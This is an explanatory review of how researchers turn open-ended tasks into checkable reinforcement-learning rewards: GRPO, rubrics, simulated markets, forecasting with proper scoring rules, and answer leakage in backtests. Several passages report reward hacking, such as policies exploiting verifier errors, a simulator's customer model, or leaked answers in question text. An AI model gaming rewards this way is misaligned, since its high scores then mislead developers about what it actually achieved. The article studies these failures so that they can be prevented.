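# Turning open-ended tasks into checkable ones through forecasting, simulation and synthetic environments

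## What makes a task checkable, and how a check can be manufactured

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when the score comes from an automatic comparison with a known answer or outcome. OpenAI's o1, which learned on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, started the current wave of this training, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI.

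Mathematics and programming suit the method because a program can compare a final number with an answer key, or run code against tests. Most paid work, such as negotiating or writing a marketing plan, has no answer key, and an employer may learn whether a new hire worked out only long after a training run has ended. Researchers have responded by reworking open-ended tasks, or building artificial worlds around them, so that a program can score the result. The reworked task always differs somewhat from the original, and the usefulness of the check depends a good deal on what was left out.

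### The training loop

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term "verifiable rewards" to Tülu 3, an open training recipe. Before that, developers mostly scored answers with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. The newer method replaces the reward model with a check.

In each round of training, the trainer gives a task to the policy, the model being trained. The policy makes several complete attempts, called rollouts. A verifier compares each rollout with the ground truth, the answer or outcome that counts as right, and returns a reward, usually 1 or 0. The verifier can be a program, a check of some records, or another model. The trainer then updates the policy to make the rewarded rollouts more likely and the others less likely.

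*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large training run of this kind, with 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and 16 rollouts per question. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule could find it. For programming, a compiler ran the code against prepared tests. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model was still weak at writing and open-domain questions, so DeepSeek went back to learned reward models for those in a later stage. It used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

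DeepSeek's update rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each rollout with the other rollouts of the same task. If rollout $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the $G$ rollouts in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of their rewards. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. With four rollouts and rewards of 1 or 0, only five cases exist:

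| Rollouts that pass | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the top and bottom rows, the four rollouts either all fail or all pass, so every reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero. The denominator is also zero, which is why implementations add a small constant to it. The advantage is therefore zero for all four rollouts, and the policy does not change because there is no difference in reward to learn from.

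Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group of attempts silent when all of them succeed or all of them fail. If a policy solves a task with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, so a task it solves one time in twenty wastes about 81% of its groups of four. Using one small model's solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that 59% of groups would be silent with four attempts and 44% with eight. About 11% of the problems would stay silent at any group size, because the model had solved them in either all or none of its 64 recorded attempts.

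*DAPO* (2025) discards groups in which every rollout gets the same reward and samples new tasks until the batch is full; adding that step raised its AIME score from 42 to 50. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues against GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it weights questions differently according to their difficulty, and some versions of GRPO now leave it out. Manufactured tasks face the same constraint, since even a flawless check provides no training signal if the policy never succeeds at the task. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

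### What makes a task open-ended

Some tasks, such as sudoku, are far easier to check than to do. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task good for training: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a note that Willison (2025) quotes, gives similar requirements for the training environment. A model must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each.

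Open-ended tasks fail to meet these conditions in several ways, often at once. There is often no agreed answer because the request doesn't specify what would count as a good one. The outcome may come late. Wei's example is a novel diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test. Many different results may be acceptable. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses requests for small web applications, where two good programs can have almost no code in common, so comparison with a single reference would fail nearly every program. Success may also depend on other people. A sales pitch works if the buyer buys, but nobody can repeat the pitch many times with the same buyer starting fresh each time.

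The verifiable frontier separates tasks that a program can check with little effort from tasks that it cannot. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading methods, places the vast majority of real-world tasks in the second group. Wei points out that people can move a task into the first group by doing the hard part of checking in advance, such as preparing an answer key or a set of tests. Each further check then takes almost no effort. Even mathematics questions can need such preparation. *DAPO* avoided comparing formulas by having a language model rewrite the questions. A question with the answer $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, for example, was changed to ask for $a+b+c$, a whole number that any program can compare.

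How soon AI could do most valuable work depends partly on which tasks can be checked, because training has so far improved AI mainly on tasks with verifiable results. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that AI will come to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. If that is roughly right, and manufactured checks are good enough, the method that worked on competition problems will extend to accounts, sales and management about as fast as people can build the tasks. If the checks mostly measure something other than the intended skill, progress on office work will depend on skills carrying over from mathematics and code, or on slower feedback from people. This uncertainty is one reason some AI timelines are short and others long. Laboratories are investing in the first possibility. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than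 $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

### Four sources of ground truth

A manufactured check needs a ground truth from somewhere, and there are four main places to get one.

Later events are the simplest source of a check. The task becomes a prediction about what will happen by a set date, and its author needs only a record that will settle it, such as an election result or a company's accounts.

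A rubric is a list of criteria, written by people, that splits a judgement of quality into smaller judgements. Jin and colleagues turn a rubric for web applications into a numerical reward for GRPO. An application scores 0 if its format or source code is invalid, 0.1 if it fails when run, and between 0.2 and 1 if it runs. A language model judges each written requirement, and the score within that range depends on how many requirements the application violates and how badly. Partial credit matters because it separates rollouts that a plain pass or fail would score the same (see the table above). Training on this reward raised the pass rate on one benchmark of such applications by 14.4 percentage points, to 41.25%.

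To build a task around a hidden original, the task's author takes something finished, removes or disguises part of it, and gives the policy the rest. For example, a software repository can be rolled back to the moment before a programmer fixed a bug. The tests that failed before the fix and passed after it can then score any proposed fix. The original has to stay hidden, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees described the danger of a model looking up later versions of the same repository.

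The fourth source is a simulator whose state is known. An environment is a software world with a state, a set of available actions, and rules for what each action changes. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for building one, which are that practice in the real world is expensive, sometimes dangerous, and impossible to repeat exactly. Because the program holds the whole state, a verifier can read the result directly from its records. *UI-Mate* (2026), which builds such tasks for models that operate a computer screen, requires every verifier to return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a finished reference state. This catches verifiers that pass before the policy has done anything and verifiers that reject the finished reference. A verifier can meet this requirement and still not match the instruction, so *UI-Mate*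 adds a separate stage that attacks and repairs the verifiers.

### One pricing decision, four ways

Suppose a software firm has 1,000 customers paying $40 a month, and its managers ask whether to raise the price to $50. A full answer depends on how many customers would leave and when, how rivals would respond, what the firm would do with the money, and how the remaining customers would feel about the increase.

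This might become the dated question "If the firm raises its price on 1 March, will it have lost more than 200 customers by 31 August?" Two hundred is the break-even point for revenue, since 800 customers at $50 bring in the same $40,000 as 1,000 at $40. The policy outputs a probability, which is checked against the billing records. One common score, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Lower is better, so if the event happens, a forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49 and a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04. The dated question leaves out whether the firm should raise its price and everything that happens after August. It also leaves out the comparison with keeping the old price. Some customers would have left at $40 too, and nobody can observe the same firm over the same six months at both prices. If the managers decide against the rise, the question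 is never answered.

Turning the task into a graded memo keeps the reasoning. An experienced pricing manager writes criteria that require the memo to work out the break-even loss, use past cancellations to estimate how many customers will leave, deal separately with customers on annual contracts, compare rivals' prices, and end in a recommendation. A model judge marks each item. This version doesn't check whether the advice was right, because a memo in favour of the price rise and a memo against it can both earn full marks.

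The hidden-original version starts from another firm that faced the same choice some years ago. The task's author collects the information its managers had, withholds their decision, and asks the policy to name the price they chose. This check is immediate and exact, but it rewards agreement with the managers even if they chose badly, and advice better than theirs scores zero.

In a simulated market, a program holds 1,000 artificial customers, each with a price at which they leave, and a rival that reacts. The policy sets a price, a simulated year passes in seconds, and the verifier reads the firm's bank balance. The trainer can reset the market and test $40 and $50 on identical customers, a comparison that the dated question did not allow. However, the result depends on how the designer modeled the customers. If the designer assumed that people leave once a price is 15% above the rival's,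 the policy will learn to charge 14% more, even if real customers would behave differently.

### Coverage, soundness, transfer and cost

How much a manufactured check is worth comes down to four tests.

Coverage is the range of tasks a check can be used on. A rubric can in principle be used on almost any task, but dated questions work only for tasks whose value shows up in a record by some deadline. Commercial demand is moving towards routine office work such as expense reports, pivot tables and customer records, which one founder described to Barber and Denain as valuable and quantifiable.

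A check is sound if a high score means success. As another interviewee put it, "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." Verifiers can accept wrong answers or reject right ones, and Gupta and Joshi collect rates for both errors. Rule-based checkers of mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject roughly 7–14% of right ones, and on general science questions they reject about half, mostly over notation and format in the cases that researchers have examined. Language models acting as verifiers are more prone to accepting wrong answers; one accepted 33.6% of them on a standard mathematics set. A verifier's error rate matters less than whether the policy can exploit the errors. In one experiment the trainers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and the policy still reached 72% on that same mathematics set, against 76% with clean rewards. Errors that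 a policy can learn to trigger are much worse, and they are more likely when a rubric and a model judge replace an answer key.

Transfer is improvement on tasks outside the training set, and for a manufactured task these must include the real task it replaced. The evidence from ordinary verifiable training is not encouraging. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) found that models trained with a verifier stayed poor at open-ended requests, whatever the source of the training prompts. With a reward model instead, training on mathematics prompts gave a score of 34.3 on one benchmark of chat answers, while training on chat prompts gave 61.2. This is only one study, but it fits what a founder told Barber and Denain in an interview, that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others. Together, they suggest that a manufactured task has to resemble the work it is for. Li and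 colleagues find that methods for testing whether an environment is correct are well established, but that research on how closely it matches the real one lags behind.

Tasks cost money to build as well as to run. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack may cost $300,000. Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, estimates that training on one task then uses about $2,400 of computing. A laboratory that saves $1,000 by buying a badly made task therefore risks wasting more than twice that amount on computing.

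## Turning real-world outcomes into a reward for forecasts

Waiting for events to happen would make training far too slow, so trainers use questions whose outcomes are already known. They show the policy only information from before the outcome and ask it for a probability. The verifier then scores that probability against the actual outcome using simple arithmetic.

### From a resolved question to a weight update

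Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe for users of the company's training service, takes its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. One question is whether Real Madrid would beat Paris Saint-Germain in a July 2025 football match. The prompt contains summaries of articles available the day before the market closed, the rule for settling the question, and the closing time. It leaves out the betting price, which the policy could copy.

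The policy produces 32 forecasts for this question. Real Madrid did not win, so the outcome $y$ is 0, and a forecast $p$ earns a reward of $1-(p-y)^2$. A forecast of 0.3 earns 0.91 and a forecast of 0.6 earns 0.64. The update makes forecasts with above-average rewards more likely, along with the reasoning that led to them. Each update combines 16 questions. After 128 updates, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's average reward on later questions had risen from 0.800 to 0.829. Always answering 0.5 would have earned 0.750, and always forecasting the share of training questions that resolved yes would have earned 0.771.

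On any single question, the forecast closest to the outcome earns the most reward. Real Madrid did not win, so the lowest of the 32 forecasts earns the most, even if nothing in the articles justified it. A policy can learn to answer 0.3 instead of 0 only from the average reward over many questions, including some where the event did happen.

### Why an honest probability earns the most

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. To see that the Brier reward is proper, let $q$ be the true probability of the event, given the information in the prompt. The outcome is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 with probability $1-q$, so the expected reward is

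$$q\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]+(1-q)\left[1-p^2\right] = 1-(p^2-2pq+q).$$

Adding and subtracting $q^2$ inside the bracket gives

$$1-(p-q)^2-q(1-q).$$

The middle term is the penalty for a wrong probability, and it is zero only when $p=q$. The last term comes from the event's own uncertainty and is the same whatever $p$ the forecaster chooses. At $q=0.7$ it is 0.21, many times the penalty for a moderately wrong forecast.

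Better information can reduce that loss, since $q$ depends on what the forecaster knows. News that a star player is injured changes $q$ for everyone who reads it. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy that searches for news articles. The paper split the policy's shortfall into an information gap (evidence it failed to find) and a reporting gap (a poor probability given the evidence it had), and measured the two separately by giving fixed sets of articles to different models. The articles that the trained policy found improved every model's Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. With the articles held constant, the trained policy beat its untrained version by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

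### How little one outcome reveals

Suppose $q=0.7$ and two rollouts forecast 0.6 and 0.7. Their expected rewards are 0.78 and 0.79, so the better forecast leads by 0.01 on average. On any one question, the gap is much larger and can favour the worse forecast. If the event happens, 0.7 earns 0.91 and 0.6 earns 0.84, so the better forecast leads by 0.07. If it does not happen, they earn 0.51 and 0.64, and the better forecast trails by 0.13. The gap therefore has a standard deviation of $0.20\times\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}$, or about 0.09. Averaging over $n$ independent questions divides this by $\sqrt{n}$, so it takes about 84 questions for the standard error to fall to 0.01, the size of the expected gap.

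In general, if a forecast is off by $d$, the number of questions needed is $4q(1-q)/d^2$, so halving the error quadruples it. An error of 0.05 would need 336 questions. Extra rollouts don't reduce this number, because all the forecasts for a question share one outcome. Closely related questions also help less than their number suggests. The Thinking Machines data contain 5,232 questions drawn from 869 events. For example, whether Real Madrid wins, whether Paris wins and whether they draw are three questions about one match.

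A single event can provide several training tasks. Ye and colleagues asked about 1,028 events on several dates before each one resolved, which made 3,965 tasks. Training on all of them gave a Brier score of 0.626 on later questions, against 0.668 for training on one date per event. These scores run from 0 to 2 because they sum the squared errors over all the options. The extra tasks contained no new outcomes, but they trained the policy on different amounts of evidence, and the gain was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

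Another option is to replace the outcome with a market price. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that when similar events are rare, the price is likely to be a much better estimate of the hidden probability than a single yes-or-no outcome. When there are many similar events, outcomes are the better guide because their noise averages out, while the market's errors may not. A policy trained only on prices would also struggle to beat the market, so they suggest combining prices with outcomes.

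### Why forecasters drop the division in GRPO

In forecasting, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes which probability the training favours. The table gives an example with four forecasts, scored with the Brier reward, for an event whose true probability is 0.7.

| Forecast | Advantage if yes | Advantage if no | Average advantage | Average after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
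| 0.5 | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 | −0.64 |
| 0.6 | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 | −0.07 |
| 0.7 | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.015 | +0.29 |
| 0.8 | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 | +0.42 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards shifts the highest average advantage from the correct forecast of 0.7 to 0.8. When the event doesn't happen, the high forecasts lose heavily and the rewards spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.146. When it happens, the rewards are closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.079. The division therefore multiplies the high forecasts' small gains by about 13 but their large losses by only about 7, so the group's update favours forecasts near 0.81, as if that were the true probability. As the policy's forecasts rise, the two standard deviations grow further apart and the target rises again.

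Bereket and Leskovec (2025) describe this feedback loop in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* and test it on simulated data with known probabilities. Standard GRPO drove the forecasts to the lowest available value for every category with a true rate below one half, and to the highest for every category above it. Removing the division reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, from 0.24 to 0.002. They then trained a small language model to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, while accuracy was nearly the same (67% and 68%).

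A developer who watched only accuracy would therefore miss the damage. Ye and colleagues also found that the division steadily worsened probability scores on real-world events from March to May 2026, while accuracy stayed about level. They proved that with more than two possible outcomes the distortion can flatten a forecast or shift probability between options, though in their runs it produced overconfidence.

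### Log score or Brier score

The main alternative to the Brier reward is the log score, $y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)$. It is also proper, since its expected value peaks at $p=q$, but it has no lower limit. If an event fails to happen, a forecast of 0.99 scores −4.6, a forecast of 0.999 scores −6.9, and a forecast of 1 scores minus infinity. The corresponding Brier rewards are 0.02, 0.002 and 0, which barely differ. The log score therefore penalizes false certainty much more heavily, but one bad miss can dominate an update.

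Trainers usually limit the damage by setting a floor, often 0.001, on the probability they score. This makes the rule slightly improper. Ye and colleagues show that when an event's true chance is below the floor, a forecaster scores better on average by reporting zero than by reporting the true chance. The Brier reward avoids this problem because it needs no floor.

In practice, the choice of scoring rule seems to matter less than the division. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on the same 7,076 questions with each of five proper rules, without the division. On 965 later questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186, the log-trained model 0.1653 and the Brier-trained model 0.1648. The log-trained model was better calibrated, with an error of 0.043 against 0.057. The weakest of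 the five rules, which concentrates on forecasts near 0.5, still improved the Brier score to 0.173. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so small differences between the trained models may not replicate.

### A small model against o1 and the market

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used outcome rewards to train a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They collected 10,000 resolved yes/no questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, and gave each a random forecast date between its opening and its scheduled close. The prompt included news headlines from before that date. For a larger run, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles. The test set had 1,265 Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had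 resolved.

They compared standard GRPO, GRPO without the division, and ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of the group average. ReMax did best with 10,000 questions, reaching a Brier score of 0.199. The larger run gave these results, with the ReMax figures combining seven forecasts per question:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
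| Untrained 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The ReMax ensemble's lead over o1 was statistically significant, but only at the 5% level. GRPO without division led o1 by almost as much, but its lead was not significant. Both were much better calibrated than o1, which was probably ten to a hundred times their size. The market was still far ahead of all three.

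Turtel and colleagues also simulated betting on every test question, buying one "yes" share when the model's probability was above the market price and one "no" share when it was below, with a cent added for costs. ReMax made $52 on $433 of purchases, a return of about 12%, GRPO without division made $54, and o1 made $39. A forecaster can profit this way even with a worse Brier score than the market. If the price is 0.50, the true probability is 0.55 and the model's forecast is 0.70, the forecast is further from the truth than the price, but a share bought at 51 cents still gains 4 cents on average. Nearly all of the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%. Where the market was confident, betting against it did no better than chance. The simulation also ignored whether anyone would have sold at the quoted price, so it is weaker evidence that the model could make money than that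 its forecasts contain some information missing from the market.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea with the log score and a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They used 5,120 training questions written from news, four rollouts per question, and no division. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and the calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. A Qwen3 model with seven times as many parameters had a Brier score of 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained 32B model gave only 0.239, so averaging out random variation does not explain the gain.

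However, the untrained model barely beat the Brier score of 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. Some of the 27% improvement may therefore come from simple corrections, such as learning that most events people ask about do not happen. In the later comparison of scoring rules, only about 28% of test questions resolved yes, so always forecasting 28% would have scored about 0.20. The trained models scored around 0.165, which shows skill beyond that constant forecast, but less than a comparison with 0.25 would suggest.

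### Drift towards 0% and 100%

When Turtel and colleagues used standard GRPO without other safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the share of these extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%. Extreme forecasts can be reasonable, and a question about whether London's highest temperature will fall within a single degree probably deserves a low number. But a forecast of exactly zero treats the event as impossible. On whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model's reasoning put the chance at "almost zero", but its final forecast was 0.000.

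Removing the division caused some answers to switch between English and Chinese or break off into nonsense. The trainers added penalties for foreign-language text, gibberish and missing explanations. With these penalties and the larger question set, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme and gibberish was less common.

Repeating questions can also cause drift. A policy that sees the same resolved question several times can learn its outcome, and it then earns the highest reward by forecasting exactly 0 or 1. Turtel and colleagues reported severe overfitting when they repeated questions, so they used each one once, in date order. But the Thinking Machines recipe makes two passes over its questions, and the model still gets better at forecasting later events, although most of the gain comes in the first pass.

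### Yes/no questions and lucky reasoning

Lee and colleagues note that it is nearly impossible to reach a correct answer in mathematics without sound intermediate reasoning, whereas a forecaster can earn a high reward just by being confident and lucky. On a yes/no question with even odds, a forecast based on worthless reasoning lands on the right side half the time. Suppose one rollout misreads the news and forecasts a probability of 0.9, while another weighs the evidence properly and forecasts 0.5. The 0.5 forecast always earns a reward of 0.75. The 0.9 forecast earns 0.99 if the event happens and 0.19 if it doesn't. Its average reward is lower, at 0.59, but half the time the update reinforces the misreading. If only 28% of questions resolve yes, a policy that always leans towards "no" is on the right side 72% of the time without any reasoning about the event.

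Free-form questions reduce this luck. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3-8B mainly on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. A policy is unlikely to name the right person by accident. The drawback is that a small language model has to judge whether the policy's answer means the same thing as the recorded one, whereas a yes-or-no forecast can be scored by comparing a number with 0 or 1. The model's judgments were correct in at least 95% of the cases the researchers checked by hand.

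The policy gives one answer and a confidence, and here $q$ stands for that stated confidence. The score is

$$S = \begin{cases}1-(q-1)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -q^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

This is the Brier score for a question with many possible answers, assuming the policy gives zero probability to every answer it did not name. It includes an added constant that makes the score zero when confidence is zero. If the named answer has a true chance $a$ of being right, the expected score at confidence $q$ is $2aq-q^2 = a^2-(q-a)^2$. This is highest at $q=a$, where it equals $a^2$, so the policy also does best by naming the most likely answer.

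Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had earlier proposed the same formula, one point for a correct answer minus the squared error of the confidence. They proved that it encourages both accuracy and calibration, and that the log score cannot safely replace the squared error. With the log version, an answer with an even chance of being right scores $0.5+\log 0.5$, or about −0.19, on average at an honest confidence of 0.5. A wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, so the policy would do better by being wrong on purpose.

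Chandak and colleagues tested this score against two other rewards. Rewarding accuracy alone ignores the stated confidence, so training does nothing to calibrate it. The model trained this way had an average score $S$ below zero, worse than if it had always stated zero confidence. Damani and colleagues found a similar problem in ordinary question answering, where a model trained on correctness alone had a calibration error of 0.37, compared with 0.03 for one trained with their formula, at nearly equal accuracy.

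Using $S$ alone kept the model calibrated but discouraged it from guessing. On a hard question where the best guess has a 10% chance of being right, an honest forecast earns only $0.1^2=0.01$ on average, while answering "Unknown" with no confidence earns 0. The model gave that answer in about 40% of samples. If every rollout in a group does so, the group provides no training signal about which guess would have been right. Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for a correct answer. The expected reward becomes $a+a^2-(q-a)^2$, which is still highest when the stated confidence is honest but raises the value of the 10% guess from 0.01 to 0.11. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples, and accuracy was higher than with $S$ alone, with no loss in calibration score.

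They also compared question formats, training on 20,000 questions each time. Training on only free-form questions raised accuracy on free-form tests from 19.3% to 22.4%, but did not improve forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus. Training on only yes/no questions improved the Metaculus forecasts but barely changed the free-form ones. An even mixture gave the best balance. The final model's training included 2,000 yes/no questions, in separate batches with the plain Brier reward.

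## Producing forecasting questions without leaking the answers

A language model's training data stop at a date called the training cutoff, so a trainer can ask the model to forecast later events whose outcomes are already known. Researchers call this backtesting. For example, if a model's cutoff is in April, a trainer working in December can ask it about an election held in July and score the forecast immediately.

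Backtesting works only if the outcome stays hidden from the model. The wording of a question can reveal it, and so can an article supplied as evidence. The model may also have learned the outcome in training, if its real cutoff was later than its developer stated. Temporal leakage is any such flow of information from after the forecast date. It inflates a model's measured forecasting skill in tests, and during training it rewards the policy for finding the answer instead of weighing the evidence.

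### From a news article to a training question

Chandak and colleagues built their training set, OpenForesight, from 248,321 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. The articles came from Forbes, the Hindustan Times, the Irish Times, Deutsche Welle and CNN. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote three questions per article, and a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, checked and edited them.

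The question about Ukraine's next prime minister, which has a deadline of 17 July 2025, is typical. It includes a line of background (parliament is due to vote), the source that will settle the question (parliament's own announcement) and the form of the answer (a full name). The answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, comes word for word from the source article, a Guardian live blog from July 2025. That date is after the training period, but the training questions have the same parts.

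| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Write three questions per article | 744,963 |
| Drop questions that the article does not clearly settle or that do not look ahead | 295,274 |
| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Rewrite or drop questions that reveal the answer | 150,500 |
| Drop unsuitable answer types, mainly numbers | 62,279 |
| Keep only events after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

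More than 40% of the questions that reached the leakage step contained the answer, even though DeepSeek-V3 had been instructed to avoid this. In the Ukraine example, a background line about a vote on Svyrydenko's nomination would have given away the answer. Llama 4 Maverick replaced such details with general wording, which fixed about 90% of the cases, and an exact text search found the rest.

Newspapers sometimes report events late, so an article supplied as evidence could also reveal a result that the question treats as still open. Chandak and colleagues therefore gave the forecaster only articles from at least a month before the resolution date. These articles still improved accuracy by 9–18% across the models tested.

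The training set cost about $2,200 to make, or four cents a question, a tiny fraction of what a task in a training environment usually costs. But the range of answers is narrow. About 65% are names of people or places, and the pipeline removes prices, sales figures and other quantities that a business might most want to forecast.

### Training with and without the leaks

Chandak and colleagues tested the filters by training Qwen3-8B on three versions of the data with identical settings. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, while training on 30,000 questions that had gone through leakage removal made it better. Training on just 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved both accuracy and Brier score further.

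The first result probably occurred because a policy can earn full reward by copying a name from the background text, which is useless when the text doesn't leak the answer. The benefit of the remaining filters is less certain because the 10,000 questions all came from Forbes, so the sets differed in more than filtering.

The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, correctly answered 33% of 302 test questions about events from May to August 2025, with no answer options to choose from. The test questions came from five news outlets that had supplied no training data, and they went through stricter checks. A model with web search looked for the earliest date each answer was public, and the researchers read the remaining questions by hand.

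### Questions that give themselves away

A question can still reveal its answer after the answer has been removed from the text. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares a backtest to a visit from a time traveller. If someone from 2035 asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040 and promises to grade the reply, the answer must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2040.

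Real datasets contain questions whose early resolution reveals the answer. A dataset from Halawi and colleagues (2024), which covers questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, includes a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a yes could have resolved that question so early. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset reveal their answers this way, as do at least 10% of those in a dataset by Tao and colleagues (2025). Keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the backtest prevents this, but leaves fewer questions about the long term.

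Questions written from news articles contain a different clue to their answers. One question in a news-based dataset by Dai and colleagues is whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened, so a forecaster who knows where the questions come from can safely answer yes.

Paleka and colleagues measured how well a model could do with such shortcuts by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on questions of this kind. Although it received no articles and could not have known the outcomes, it correctly answered more than 80% of the yes/no questions and up to 80% of those with four options, where guessing would get 25%. When the researchers rebuilt the question-writing process with a newer model and better instructions, accuracy on four-option questions fell to 55%,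 still more than twice the rate of guessing. On yes/no questions that people had written for the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, DeBERTa scored 55% and 59% respectively, where guessing would get 50%. This test takes little compute, and trainers could run it on any new set of questions before using them.

### Searches that return later facts

Many forecasting systems let the model search the web, with a filter meant to exclude pages from after the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. Even with the filter on, searches returned at least one page that revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

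Often the page had changed after publication. For a question from November 2021 about North Korean missile launches, the search returned a launch database that dated from 2017 but contained entries up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Other pages displayed the wrong date. Even an omission can reveal an outcome. For example, if a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, it shows that there was none by 2024.

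El Lahib and colleagues then gave GPT-OSS-120B pages for 93 questions whose answers Google had returned. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, little better than always saying 50%, and 0.108 with pages that contained the answer or strong hints. Researchers could easily mistake such a gain from leaked answers for a major improvement in forecasting.

The order of search results can also leak information, even if every page containing later facts is deleted. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, and a high-ranking result explained the Electoral College. The date had no special connection with American elections until the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, so the search engine's ranking presumably reflected that later association.

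The most thorough remedy is to search a frozen archive instead of the web. Chandak and colleagues used Common Crawl News, which stores monthly copies of articles that nobody edits afterwards. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) uses 7.36 million articles from the same source to test a model over a simulated three months. The model can open only articles published up to the current simulated day and has no internet access. The main drawback is that Reuters, the Associated Press and many other outlets no longer let Common Crawl copy their pages. Both projects also rank articles with a modern Qwen model, so although the archive excludes later text, the rankings may still reflect associations the Qwen model learned from such text.

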